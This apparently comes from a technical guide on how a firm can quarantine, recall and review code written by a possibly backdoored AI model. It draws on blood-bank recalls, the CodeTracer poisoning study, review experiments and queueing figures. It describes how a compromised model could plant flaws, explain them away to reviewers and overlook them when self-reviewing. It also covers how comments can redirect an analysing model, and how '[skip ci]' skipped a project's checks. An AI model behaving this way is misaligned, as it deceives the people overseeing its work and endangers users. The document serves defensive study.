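One of the disabled repositories, Azure/functions-action, contained the official tool for deploying programs from GitHub to Microsoft's Azure Functions. Every automated deployment that used the tool's standard label stopped working. Three hours later, Wallen asked on Microsoft's support site whether to switch to something else (*GitHub action `Azure/functions-action` down*, 2026). Microsoft first described the problem as a policy violation and, 12 minutes later, as an "internal management issue". It recommended several other ways to deploy. *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*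 (Expert Insights, 9 June 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that it had restored all the repositories after review.

Acting within minutes was reasonable for malware that steals passwords when somebody opens a folder. But Microsoft's customers lost a tool without being told why or what to use instead. When the firm holds something others depend on, it should send them the reason, a contact and an alternative at the same time. It should also include their losses in the cost of holding. A hold that stops 20 teams at $1,000 each costs $20,000, so an expected saving of $1,000 does not justify it.

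Kurmi advises users to refer to such tools by an exact commit instead of a label that can move. This prevents silent changes, but the commit becomes unavailable when the whole repository does. A firm with its own copy could have kept deploying, but it would need to know when somebody quarantines the original. For this reason, PyPI now publishes each project's quarantine status in a form that installers and mirrors (servers that keep copies) can read.

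### When the deadline passes

If the deadline arrives before anybody has finished the checks, the firm should compare only the remaining costs and benefits, because it can't recover the two days it has already lost. Suppose each further day of delay costs $100 and the checks still cost $100. It is then worth waiting up to nine more days for the checks on B's checkout change, because ($1,000 − $100) ÷ $100 is 9, and up to about three more days for those on the unrecorded checkout change. It is not worth waiting at all for the checks on B's change to the reporting tool.

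PyPI keeps a project in quarantine until an administrator acts, which suits a quarantine full of malware. Nearly everything in the firm's quarantine is harmless, so under the same policy useful work would accumulate there and developers would start looking for ways round the quarantine.

If held changes are released automatically, a fortnight of staff holidays could let them all through, and so could an attacker who floods the queue. The firm therefore sets the default according to the possible loss. A low-loss change goes live when its deadline passes, with a switch to turn the new feature off. A high-loss change stays blocked, and a named deputy must get the checks done or have another model rewrite the change before the extra days run out.

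### Emergency fixes

Suppose attackers are exploiting a hole in the checkout page, and the firm expects to lose $5,000 an hour until it closes the hole. Holding B's fix for two days would cost $240,000 and save $1,000, so the firm should not hold it.

Replacing B's fix may still be worthwhile. If A writes the fix instead, the expected loss from a planted flaw falls from $2,000 to $20. If delay costs $5,000 an hour, that saving justifies waiting about 24 minutes. If A needs longer, the firm should merge B's fix and replace it later.

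An emergency exception still needs conditions. The example firm requires an incident number and a second person who reads the change before it goes live. The firm completes the skipped checks within three days and keeps the previous version ready to restore. It also investigates how the emergency arose, because an attacker who controls B might publicise a vulnerability to get an unchecked fix into the product. If one change in ten goes through as an emergency, either the quarantine is too slow or people are misusing the exception.

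### People who work around the gate

The attacker in the June case got past the project's automated checks. Kurmi reports that the malicious commit's message contained "[skip ci]", which stops them from running. Developers use the same marker for harmless edits, such as corrections to documentation. The author of a change should not be able to switch off its checks, and Kurmi recommends that another person review every commit.

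Employees have milder motives for resisting a hold, but more opportunities to do so. In a 2025 survey by Cloudsmith, which has a commercial interest in the result, only 67% of developers reviewed AI-generated code before every deployment. Developers who skip a review that takes minutes are unlikely to accept a two-day hold without complaint.

Under the holding rule, a developer can even benefit from a bad record. With a known source, the firm holds B's change if the loss would exceed $600,000. With no record, the score is lower, and the firm holds the change only if the loss would exceed about $1.44 million. A developer whose change falls between those amounts could get it released by deleting the record. To prevent this, the firm scores any new change without a record as if the least trusted model in use had written it. Changes from before the gateway existed can keep the lower score, since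 nobody removed their records to avoid a hold. To prevent similar manipulation, a change with "model A" typed into its record gets A's score only if the gateway has a matching entry.

A developer can also copy B's code by hand and present it as their own. The firm can look for this by comparing the number of requests each team sends through the gateway with the number of AI-written changes the team records. If a team sends as many requests as before but its recorded changes halve in the month after the quarantine begins, the firm should ask the team how long its changes have been waiting.

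## Finding and rechecking artefacts already in use

Quarantine covers the 400 changes from model B that nobody has merged yet. The firm's products already contain 10,000 recorded changes from B and the 16,000 unrecorded changes, of which B may have written about 6,400. A *recall* means finding such artefacts after a downgrade, rechecking them and replacing them where needed.

### How blood banks trace earlier donations

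American blood banks have a similar problem when a regular donor screens positive for HIV, because the donor's earlier blood may already be in hospitals or in patients. Under the federal rule 21 CFR 610.46, as it currently appears in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), the blood bank has three calendar days to search its records for the donor's earlier donations. It must quarantine those still in date and tell the hospitals that received them to do the same. Within 45 days of the positive screen, it must send the hospitals the result of a further test on the new donation. The blood bank and hospitals then release, destroy or relabel the held blood according to that result. If the result is positive, the hospitals must make reasonable attempts to notify patients who received the blood within 12 weeks.

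The quarantine comes before the further test, so the blood can be held without proof that the donor is infected. It usually covers donations back to 12 months before the donor's last negative screen, because a recently infected donor can still test negative. The search depends on old records, and in 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended how long they must be kept to 10 years.

A recall of AI-written code can follow this timetable, but the firm has no final retest that detects planted flaws as accurately as the one used on donated blood detects infection. *Fulminant Transfusion-Associated Hepatitis E Virus Infection Despite Screening, England, 2016–2020* reports that investigators retested 98 earlier donations from donors with hepatitis E and found nine infected ones that routine screening had missed.

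Timing also matters differently for blood donations and model outputs. *The Value of Hepatitis E Screening Sensitivity* reports that 48 of 211 German donors had given an earlier infected donation, typically 11 days before the one that led to the investigation, while the clean earlier donations typically came 91 days before. The most recent blood is therefore the most suspect. But a model version is one fixed set of weights, so if B's publisher released B with a backdoor, B's first change is as suspect as its last.

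Donated blood is hard to trace after a few years, even though, unlike code, it expires within weeks or months. In *HTLV-1/2 Infection in Blood Donors from a Non-Endemic Area*, Catalan investigators tried to trace 52 blood components from donors with HTLV, a virus that can cause leukaemia. Hospitals could account for only 31, and the investigators were able to test only six recipients, all of whom tested negative. Many of the other recipients had died.

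### The recall procedure

The example firm uses six steps:

1. Stop automatic deletion, and copy the logs, prompts, raw outputs and model weights to storage that nobody can edit.
2. Fix the exposure window.
3. List every artefact that the model made, or may have made, in that window, sorted by provenance grade.
4. Add whatever people or models built or trained from those artefacts.
5. Rank the list by possible loss and by any lead about the trigger.
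6. Recheck, replace or accept each artefact, and record who decided and why.

The firm begins the first four steps as soon as the panel confirms a downgrade for suspected compromise, even if the model stays in limited use. These steps take little effort, and evidence disappears if the firm waits. How far the firm goes with the other two depends on the trust scores.

A provisional window can err on the wide side, since it is easier to remove artefacts from the list than to discover later that some are missing. The window ends when the gateway stopped accepting requests for the model. Its start depends on what the last good check could have missed. A matching hash rules out a swapped file at the time of the check, so for a swap the window can start there. A clean backdoor scan does not shorten the window, because a scan can miss a backdoor that was present from the beginning. The firm has already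 ruled out a swap of B, so any fault came with the file and the window covers all nine months.

The list for B starts with the 10,000 changes recorded under its name. The firm searches model A's declared changes too, because some of those labels may be wrong. The 16,000 unknown changes go on a separate list with a lower score, because mixing them with the others would overstate what the firm knows about them.

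Step 4 is easy to underestimate. A developer may have copied B's input check into three other products, and A may have imitated B's code after reading it as context for a task. The stored prompts show which tasks included B's code. The firm also checks packages that customers have installed, search indexes that contain B's documents, and models trained on B's output. In each case, it traces B's influence until it reaches something that would be the same if B had never written the original.

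### What CoSAI's framework covers

The advice on evidence in CoSAI's October 2025 incident framework suits step 1. Responders should make forensic copies before they contain an incident, including copies of the model's weights and any database it retrieves documents from. They should also document each containment action and keep a chain of custody (a record of everyone who has handled the evidence).

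The firm can block B at the gateway first and copy the weights afterwards, because blocking destroys nothing. Copying first is sensible if containment means wiping a server.

CoSAI recommends removing the cause by deleting poisoned data, rebuilding the search indexes made from it, and rolling the model back to a secure version. Responders then try to reproduce the attack. Service returns in phases, with approval from the organisation's leaders at key points and closer monitoring.

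All of this repairs the system that contains the model, but neither the response workflow nor the six sample playbooks include a step for finding code or documents that the model had already produced. The closest instructions cover material that the system will read again, such as an agent's stored memories. The framework recommends filtering and moderating outputs, but this affects only what the model writes next. A firm could complete the workflow and restore a clean model while 100 planted flaws remained in its products.

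### Which artefacts to recheck first

The holding rule also works for code in use, with the cost of a recheck in place of the cost of delay. Suppose a recheck costs $100 and catches half of planted flaws (all figures illustrative):

| Possible loss | Changes from B | Saving per recheck at today's score of 0.1% | Saving per recheck at 1%, once a planted flaw is confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 300 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
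| $250,000 | 1,000 | $125 | $1,250 |
| $20,000 | 8,700 | $10 | $100 |

At today's score, the firm should recheck the 1,300 changes in the top two rows. This costs $130,000 and saves an expected $425,000. Rechecking 1,300 changes at random would cost the same but save only about $67,000, because most of them could do little damage.

If somebody confirms a planted flaw, every saving rises tenfold and the bottom row breaks even too. The firm should then plan to recheck all 10,000 changes, starting with the top row. The possible loss here covers only future damage, so the firm also has to search its server logs for signs that somebody has already used the flaw.

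### What a random sample can establish

It is tempting to avoid most of this work by checking a few hundred changes and, if they are clean, declaring the rest safe.

Suppose specialists check 300 of B's changes, chosen at random, and find no planted flaw. As before, if 1% of B's changes were harmful, there would be only about a 5% chance of this result, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. But 1% of B's 10,000 changes is 100, as many harmful changes as the firm expects if B is compromised.

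The calculation also assumes that the specialists recognise every planted flaw they see. If they recognise only half, the same clean sample is consistent with a rate of about 2%, or 200 harmful changes.

Rarer flaws need far larger samples. The number of reviews needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one flaw is:

reviews = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − rate × share of flaws that reviewers catch)

At a rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives about 3,000 reviews, or about 6,000 if reviewers catch half of the harmful changes. The formula assumes an infinite pool. For a pool of 10,000 changes, the figures are about 2,600 and 5,200, which is still a quarter to a half of everything B wrote. A sample of 300 would miss all ten harmful changes about three times in four.

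Random sampling can find one flaw without finding them all. A random 3,000 of B's 10,000 changes would contain, on average, three of the ten harmful ones, leaving the other seven in use. Sampling can therefore help the firm decide whether B is compromised, as it does when the panel considers reinstating B, but it cannot show that the unchecked changes are safe.

Medical investigators also can't conclude that a risk is zero because they found no cases. *Risk of HIV transmission by healthcare workers* reviews 16 investigations of patients treated by HIV-positive staff, none of which found a transmission. Even in the study with the lowest upper limit, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.159%. The same method gives an upper limit of about 8.6% for the smallest study, which tested 41 patients. Only 12,924 of the 32,899 exposed patients were tested, and they may have differed from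 the rest. The firm would introduce the same bias if its specialists replaced long, complicated changes in the sample with ones that were easier to read.

### Using a lead

A lead lets reviewers search where the flaws are likely to be. Suppose B wrote 500 payment changes and a specialist confirms a planted flaw in one of them. If a compromised B harms 20% of its payment changes and hardly any others, about 100 of those 500 are harmful. Checking 100 payment changes would cover about 20 harmful ones, while checking 100 changes chosen at random from all of B's work would cover about one. Checking all 500 would cover nearly every harmful change with a twentieth of the effort of checking everything B wrote.

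If the firm knows the trigger, it can narrow the search further, but it has to search the stored prompts as well as the finished code, because the change may contain no trace of the trigger. The trigger may have been a date, a line in the project's instructions or the formatting of a file that somebody has since reformatted.

The lead may also be wrong, or the attacker may have planted more than one kind of flaw, so the firm uses nine in ten of its reviews to check changes that fit the lead and the tenth to check a random choice from the rest. If the random reviews find a flaw unrelated to payments, the firm should revise the ranking.

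### The 16,000 unrecorded changes

The firm uses easily gathered evidence to sort the unrecorded changes into groups. Treating them all as B's would more than double the recall. Leaving them all out would be worse, since a compromised B would have put about 64 harmful changes among them.

Suppose access lists and bills show that 6,000 of the changes came from teams with no account on B's server. Their developers could still have used a copy of B elsewhere, so the firm lowers its estimate of B's share of this group from 40% to 5%, not to zero. If B wrote 6,400 unrecorded changes in all, about 300 of them are in this group, and the other 6,100 make up 61% of the remaining 10,000 changes.

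| Group | Chance that B wrote a change | Trust score | Loss above which a $100 recheck is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 changes from teams without access | 5% | about 0.007% | about $2.9 million |
| 10,000 other changes | 61% | about 0.06% | about $330,000 |

No change on the firm's list could cost as much as $2.9 million, so after a few hours checking the access lists, the firm doesn't need to recheck any of the first group for now. In the second group, it rechecks the changes that could put $2 million at stake. Trying to identify the source of a help-page change would cost more than the answer is worth.

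Once somebody has found a planted flaw, the source matters less, because the firm can search all its code for the same pattern, including changes with false records. The search finds only copies and close variants of the known flaw, so a clean result does not clear a change that B might have harmed in some other way.

### Reverting, rewriting or rechecking in place

Each way of dealing with a suspect change can cause new faults. Nobody seems to have measured these faults for this kind of recall, so the comparison of the options relies on reasoning and on figures for ordinary AI-written code.

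| Option | What it does about a planted flaw | New faults it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Revert to the version before the change | Removes it, if the earlier version was clean | Brings back whatever the change had fixed, and breaks later code that depends on it |
| Rewrite with another model | Removes it, unless the new model copies it | Ordinary mistakes, in code that nobody has yet used |
| Recheck in place | Removes only what reviewers recognise | Few, but people may trust the code more than it deserves |
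| Accept | Leaves it | None |

Reverting works best for a recent change that little else depends on. If the discount field went live last week, the firm can remove it the same afternoon. Once the field has been in use for nine months, customers hold discount codes and the accounts system needs a discount column, so removing the forty lines of code could break the checkout. Reverting a security fix is especially risky because it reopens a hole that attackers may already know about.

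Rewriting everything, as in Banerjee's scenario, has the less obvious drawback of introducing new vulnerabilities. If 5% of AI-written changes contain an ordinary vulnerability, B's 10,000 changes began with about 500. Suppose nine months of use have exposed 100 of these, leaving 400. A full rewrite by model A would remove those 400 and any planted flaws, but it would introduce about 500 new ordinary vulnerabilities, a net increase of 100. If there is a 10% chance that B is compromised, the expected number of planted flaws is only ten, so the rewrite would probably make the firm's products less safe. If B is certainly compromised, the rewrite would remove about 100 planted flaws and leave the firm with 100 more ordinary ones. That may be worthwhile, since an attacker already knows where to look for the planted flaws. The firm should give A the specification and the tests but not B's code,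 so that A does not reproduce the flaw.

Rechecking in place leaves working code alone, so it suits most of the list, but it misses some flaws. If reviewers catch half, 50 of 100 planted flaws remain in code that is now marked as approved. A change that scored 1% before the recheck still scores about 0.5% after passing it, and the record should show that figure instead of the word "cleared".

Accepting the risk is reasonable for a change that could do little harm. The firm records who accepted it and what would make the firm reconsider, such as a confirmed flaw in B's work. It can also limit possible damage without changing the code, for instance by blocking the program's outside connections.

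### Tracing a bad completion to its training data

A confirmed flaw raises the question of how the model learned to write it. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, present CodeTracer, a tool that starts from one malicious completion and searches for the training files that taught it. It does not need gradients, the signals that adjust a model's weights during training, because companies rarely keep them. It works in three stages:

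1. A language model reads the prompt and the bad code, and writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour, including the disguises it might take.
2. A second program converts the bad code and every function in the training files into lists of numbers that represent what the code does. Each file gets the score of its most similar function, and the 500 closest files go forward.
3. The language model compares each of these files with the description and decides whether both contain the same unsafe logic.

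Scoring each file by its closest function matters because a poisoned file may contain only a few bad lines, which would hardly affect an average over the whole file.

Gao and colleagues poisoned the further training of a coding model with 20 bad files among 80,000 clean ones (140 bad files for one attack). They tried eight attacks and three kinds of flaw, such as code that switches off certificate checks on web connections. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, whereas the rival methods usually missed more than half. It took about 47 seconds and $0.33 per bad completion. Removing the files it identified cut the attacks' success rate from between 17% and 89% to at most 3%.

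Two further attacks targeted the tool itself. Padding the malicious functions with irrelevant code raised the share of missed files to 5%, and comments telling the language model to ignore the code left it at 2%.

CodeTracer's false-alarm rate looks negligible, but it wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. In the tests with 20 poisoned files, well over half of the files it flagged were clean. Someone who only wants to delete suspect files can tolerate that, but it is a poor basis for accusing whoever wrote them. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* adds that the three flaws are common in harmless code, so a low false-alarm rate means little unless the clean files included similar code. It also notes that the same model family writes the description and judges the files.

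CodeTracer needs the data used in the further training. Its tests assume that the original model was clean and that users report bad completions honestly. An attacker could submit a fake report to get good data deleted, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person screen the reports.

The example firm doesn't have B's training data, so only B's publisher could run this search on it. But the firm could search the data it used to fine-tune B to write server configurations. If the fine-tuned model produced a planted flaw and CodeTracer found nothing similar in that data, the firm would have more reason to suspect B itself.

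In the same paper, CodeQL missed 47% to 100% of the poisoned files for one kind of flaw, depending on the attack, and a language model asked to spot them missed 62% to 89%. Some of these files hid the flaw in comments, which scanners don't check, so the figures are not miss rates for deployed code. They do suggest that a recheck may catch fewer than half of disguised flaws.

### Reporting duties

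If the firm recalls an artefact, it may have to inform the authorities. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Most of its other requirements follow in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The reporting duties also cover products that were on sale before then, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), so they apply to the firm's older releases too.

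A manufacturer must report two kinds of event: a vulnerability that somebody is actively exploiting, and a severe incident that affects a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives these deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident

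The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), organisations that look after open-source software must also report, to the extent that they help develop the product.

The firm's 10% suspicion of B, with no flaw found, appears to be neither kind of event. The firm clearly has to report a planted flaw that attackers are using. It is less clear whether it has to report a confirmed planted flaw that nobody has used. According to TechTarget, routine bugs are exempt, but severe incidents include the introduction of malicious code into a product. A missing input check looks like a routine bug, but if a backdoor caused it, somebody put it there on purpose. The firm should get a lawyer's view on this before such a case arises, because 24 hours leaves little time to settle the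 question. It should also log who confirmed each finding and when, since the deadlines run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware.

The first report does not have to be complete. TechTarget quotes Commission guidance that expects manufacturers to update their notifications as an investigation advances. Other laws may apply at the same time. CoSAI lists the EU's NIS2 for critical infrastructure, DORA for financial institutions and GDPR for personal data, along with several American laws, and recommends legal advice because their deadlines differ.

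### A recall drill

An assessor can test most of this procedure without waiting for a compromise. CoSAI recommends practical drills that measure response times, and this one needs little equipment:

1. Choose a model version that the firm used at least six months ago, and name it without warning, by its hash or dated identifier.
2. Ask for every artefact it made or may have made, with the provenance grade, present location, owner, possible loss and anything built from it.
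3. Record how long the firm takes to produce a first list and a complete one.
4. Compare the list with 50 artefacts that the assessor already knows came from that version.
5. Pick ten entries and ask the firm to switch off or replace them on a test system.

The 50 known artefacts must come from a source that the firm does not use to compile the list, such as the session histories on developers' machines. Otherwise, the assessor would only be comparing the gateway's log with itself. If the list contains 47 of the 50, the firm has found about 94% of that version's work, with a plausible range of about 83% to 99%.

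Three days is a reasonable limit for the complete list, since it matches the blood banks' deadline for searching their records and the Act's 72-hour notification deadline. A firm that takes two days and finds 48 of the 50 has a better recall system than one that exports its gateway log in ten minutes but finds only 30.

The assessor should repeat the drill with a version that the firm has never knowingly used. The example firm should answer that no artefact is recorded under that version and that 16,000 have no known source, rather than answering "none".

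## Bringing in human reviewers

A recall drill tests whether the firm can find a model's work, but a person still has to judge that work and make the final decision on holds and downgrades. The example firm's developers produce about 205 AI-assisted changes per working day, so people can carefully review only a minority of them. *Escalation* means passing a decision to a person or body with more authority or expertise. The firm has to decide beforehand who gets which cases, how long they have to respond, and what happens if they don't.

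### Four tiers

All limits in the table are illustrative.

| Tier | What brings a case here | Time limit | Powers | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | Every AI-written change | 30 minutes | Release the change, or hold it and pass it on | An unfinished check counts as failed, and the case goes to a reviewer |
| Trained reviewer | The holding rule favours a hold, or a check fails | Two working days | Release, reject, or have another model rewrite the change | A low-loss change goes live with an off switch; a high-loss change stays blocked and goes to a named deputy |
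| Specialist panel | A reviewer suspects a planted flaw, two reviewers disagree, or the possible loss exceeds $5 million | 72 hours | The reviewer's powers, plus confirming or cancelling a downgrade | The change stays blocked and the case goes to the executive |
| Executive | The panel cannot meet or agree, or the decision would stop a whole product | Four hours, day or night | Suspend any model, stop all AI-written changes, accept a loss above the panel's limit, reassign staff | A deputy decides, and the change stays blocked until then |

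Suppose that of the 205 changes made each day, about 40 go to a reviewer and two go to the panel, while the executive gets one case a month. If the executive got one every day, they would soon approve them without reading them.

Anyone who finds attackers already using a planted flaw should go straight to the executive and the security engineer on duty. The executive can suspend a model but can't lift a downgrade that the panel has confirmed, because someone responsible for this quarter's sales has a strong reason to want the model back in use.

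### Who takes a model offline

In CoSAI's example matrix of roles, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, legal staff are consulted, and the communications team is kept informed.

This settles whose decision it is. CoSAI tells organisations to adapt the matrix and to define their own decision thresholds, so the firm has several gaps to fill:

| Open question | Example firm's answer |
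|---|---|
| How much evidence is enough? | One confirmed planted flaw, or a probability of compromise above the model's suspension threshold (20% for model B) |
| How fast must it happen? | The gateway blocks the model within 15 minutes of the decision |
| Who decides if the commander is unreachable? | The duty engineer, provisionally |
| Does the commander have to wait for legal advice? | No, the lawyers get a call at the same time |
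| Who speaks for teams that rely on the model? | The panel member who comes from such a team |

The matrix also makes an AI engineer both accountable for the technical investigation and responsible for doing it. If that engineer chose the model or runs its server, the firm should appoint an investigator from another team.

### The case file

A reviewer with an hour to spare can't read everything the firm has written about model B. The case file has to fit on a page. This one concerns one of B's 400 changes that were waiting when the firm downgraded the model (all values illustrative):

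| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Artefact | 62 lines that check gift-card balances at checkout, hash e27b…90c4 |
| Provenance grade | Verified: model B, through the firm's gateway |
| Trust score | 0.1%, could be as low as 0.01% or as high as 2% |
| Main inputs | 10% chance that B is compromised; 1% chance that a compromised B harms a change (a guess, and 20% if B targets payment code) |
| Possible loss | $2 million |
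| Checks run | Functional tests and two code scanners found nothing; no outside connections on the isolated machine; model A's version rejects a negative amount that B's version accepts |
| Checks not finished | Two of nine exploit tests |
| Decision asked for | Look for a planted security flaw. Then choose: release the change as it is, or have model A rewrite it? |
| Deadline and default | Thursday, 16:00; after that, the change stays blocked and goes to the deputy |

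The reviewer here has to choose between two actions, and the obvious thing to investigate is the difference between the two models' versions. Asking only "Please review" would invite a general opinion on the code.

Nobody seems to have tested whether such a file leads to better decisions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners about AI-written pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review). It lists the effect of provenance summaries on approval as a question for future experiments. Most respondents said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, but they described much the same checks and technical reasons for stopping a review in both cases.

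### Keeping the reviewer independent

The model that wrote a change can usually explain it fluently. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), a proposal for review by AI agents, warns that people tend to accept detailed, authoritative-looking descriptions of a change without verifying them. If the model is suspect, the description may also be part of the attack. For example, a backdoored B could falsely state that another part of the program already rejects negative amounts. The firm therefore leaves B's explanation out of the case file, and a reviewer who asks for it should test each statement in it.

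Models often catch ordinary mistakes when they review their own code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers gave several models 89 pieces of their own code that a formal proof had shown to be vulnerable, and the models recognised 70 of them (79%) as vulnerable. But an attacker who trains a model to plant a flaw can also train it to overlook that flaw, so we can't use the 79% to predict how a compromised B would do.

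An assistant from B's family may have inherited the same backdoor, so the firm gives its reviewers one from a different family. That assistant can also be attacked, for example through instructions addressed to it in a comment in the held code. CoSAI warns investigators that AI tools for analysing incidents may become targets, and recommends running them in isolated environments.

The author of a change should not release it alone. Authors want their work to go live, and they may share the misunderstanding that let a flaw through. Requiring a second person also hinders an intruder who has stolen the author's account, as the attacker in the Red Hat case had stolen a developer's. The author can still answer the reviewer's questions.

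### When cases arrive faster than people can decide them

Suppose the firm has six reviewers who each clear eight cases a day, or 48 together, and 40 cases arrive. The spare capacity looks wasteful, but it is what keeps the wait short. If cases arrive at random and the time each one takes varies widely around an hour, queueing theory gives:

average wait = chance that every reviewer is busy ÷ (cases cleared per day − cases arriving per day)

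| Cases arriving per day | Chance that every reviewer is busy | Average wait before a reviewer starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 59% | 35 minutes |
| 44 | 78% | 1.6 hours |
| 46 | 89% | 3.5 hours |
| 47 | 94% | 7.5 hours, almost a full working day |

An increase from 40 to 47 cases is less than a fifth, yet the wait becomes about 13 times as long.

The figure of 48 cases a day may also be too high. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If each case took 11.8% longer, the team could clear only about 43 a day, and the wait with 40 arrivals a day would rise from 35 minutes to more than two hours.

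After B's downgrade, 70 cases arrive each day, up from 40. Of the extra 30, 10 come from the weekly sample of 50 new changes from B, and 20 are rechecks of B's older work. The team falls 22 cases behind every day, or 110 in a five-day week. By the end of that week, a new case waits more than two days, and clearing the backlog would take almost three weeks even if arrivals immediately returned to 40 a day. The 1,300 rechecks take 65 working days at 20 a day, by which time the backlog would exceed 1,400.

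Raising the threshold for a recheck is the cheapest remedy. Of the 1,300 rechecks, 1,000 would cost $100 each, and each would save an expected $125. Dropping these 1,000 costs the firm an expected $25,000 net but shortens the surge from 65 days to 15. The firm reinstates them if someone later confirms a planted flaw in B's work.

That still leaves 15 days at 70 cases. The firm can take three more steps:

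| Step | Workload per day | Capacity per day |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | 70 | 48 |
| Model A writes the high-loss changes that B would have written, which removes 12 cases | 58 | 48 |
| Reviewers take rechecks from the same product in batches, which saves a quarter of the time on each | Equivalent to 53 | 48 |
| One trained reviewer joins from another team | Equivalent to 53 | 56 |

With all three steps, the average wait is a little over two hours, and no single step would be enough. With batching, a reviewer who has just approved five similar changes may expect the sixth to be fine. Borrowing a reviewer helps quickly only if that person already knows the work, so the firm should train a few spare people before it needs them.

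If the queue still grows, the firm should have the gateway limit how much B writes. A developer can ask for another change in seconds, and letting unreviewed work pile up only postpones the delay.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers adopted AI at different times, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's monthly output after adoption with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

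The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, of which the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI use in their more cautious estimate. Code review changed as well:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
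| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. Reviewers absorbed the extra work mostly by approving it without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to about 32%, and their number grew about ninefold.

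AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They did not go through more rounds of review, which conflicts with the 11.8% figure. The two analyses cover different projects and control for different things, so the firm should measure its own reviewers.

Merge rates stayed flat and the share of changes that developers had to undo fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that such measures miss defects and incidents. They would almost always miss a planted flaw, since developers don't undo a change over a flaw they haven't noticed. The review figures are also simple trends at one company that gave its developers unlimited AI tools. They show only what happened as AI use grew, and other firms may manage that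 growth better.

### How often reviewers find a planted flaw

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 volunteers, most of them working engineers, to review a code change with two vulnerabilities. The change put sensitive information into an error message and protected passwords with MD5, which attackers can break. The researchers told some participants to look for security problems and also gave some of that group a checklist.

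| Instructions | Participants | Found the exposed information | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a checklist written for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Counting both vulnerabilities together, the instruction raised the share found from 12% to 54%, a factor of about four and a half. Braz and colleagues say it made detection eight times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The gain is large for one sentence, so the firm uses the case file to tell the reviewer to look for a planted flaw. The checklists made no significant difference.

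The type of flaw matters just as much. In the experiment behind *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 developers each reviewed a change with one planted vulnerability. Of the 80 who received a database query open to SQL injection, a notorious form of attack, 52 (65%) found it. The other 66 received code that was missing a check on a quantity, and only 14 (21%) noticed. After the researchers told everyone who had failed that the change contained a vulnerability, 45 of the 66 still didn't find the missing check. An attacker who can choose which flaw to plant would presumably choose the kind that reviewers tend to miss.

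In both experiments, each volunteer reviewed a single change. Every change contained a flaw, and nobody had tried to disguise it. By contrast, at a score of 0.1%, a reviewer at the firm who handles eight cases a day would encounter a planted flaw about once in 125 working days, and never if B is sound.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could take back an answer given too quickly. Code reviewers can usually revise their answers, so the effect may be weaker for them, but no one has measured it well for planted flaws in code.

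### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, warned that users may think AI-generated code is more secure than human code. The respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* mostly reported the opposite. Attitudes may have changed in two years, but people's descriptions of their own caution are weak evidence of how they behave in practice.

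In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) watched 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs containing planted quality problems, most of them unrelated to security. The developers did some reviews without help and started others from a review by GPT-4. In a third condition, they received a review that listed every planted problem and that the researchers presented as automatically generated.

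In one code review experiment, developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised and mostly focused on the code it flagged. With its help, they found more minor problems but no more serious ones. The automated review saved them no time, because they had to check each comment against the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI review agents, still cites the experiment as a reason for caution, although GPT-4 is an old model.

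Tufano and colleagues found that the AI review redirected developers' attention, though they don't report that it made developers worse at finding serious problems. The redirection worries the firm because an attacker who controlled the reviewing model could use it to keep people busy with harmless lines. The firm's reviewers therefore read the code and write down a provisional verdict before they open the score and the check results.

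### Planted test cases, second readings and rotation

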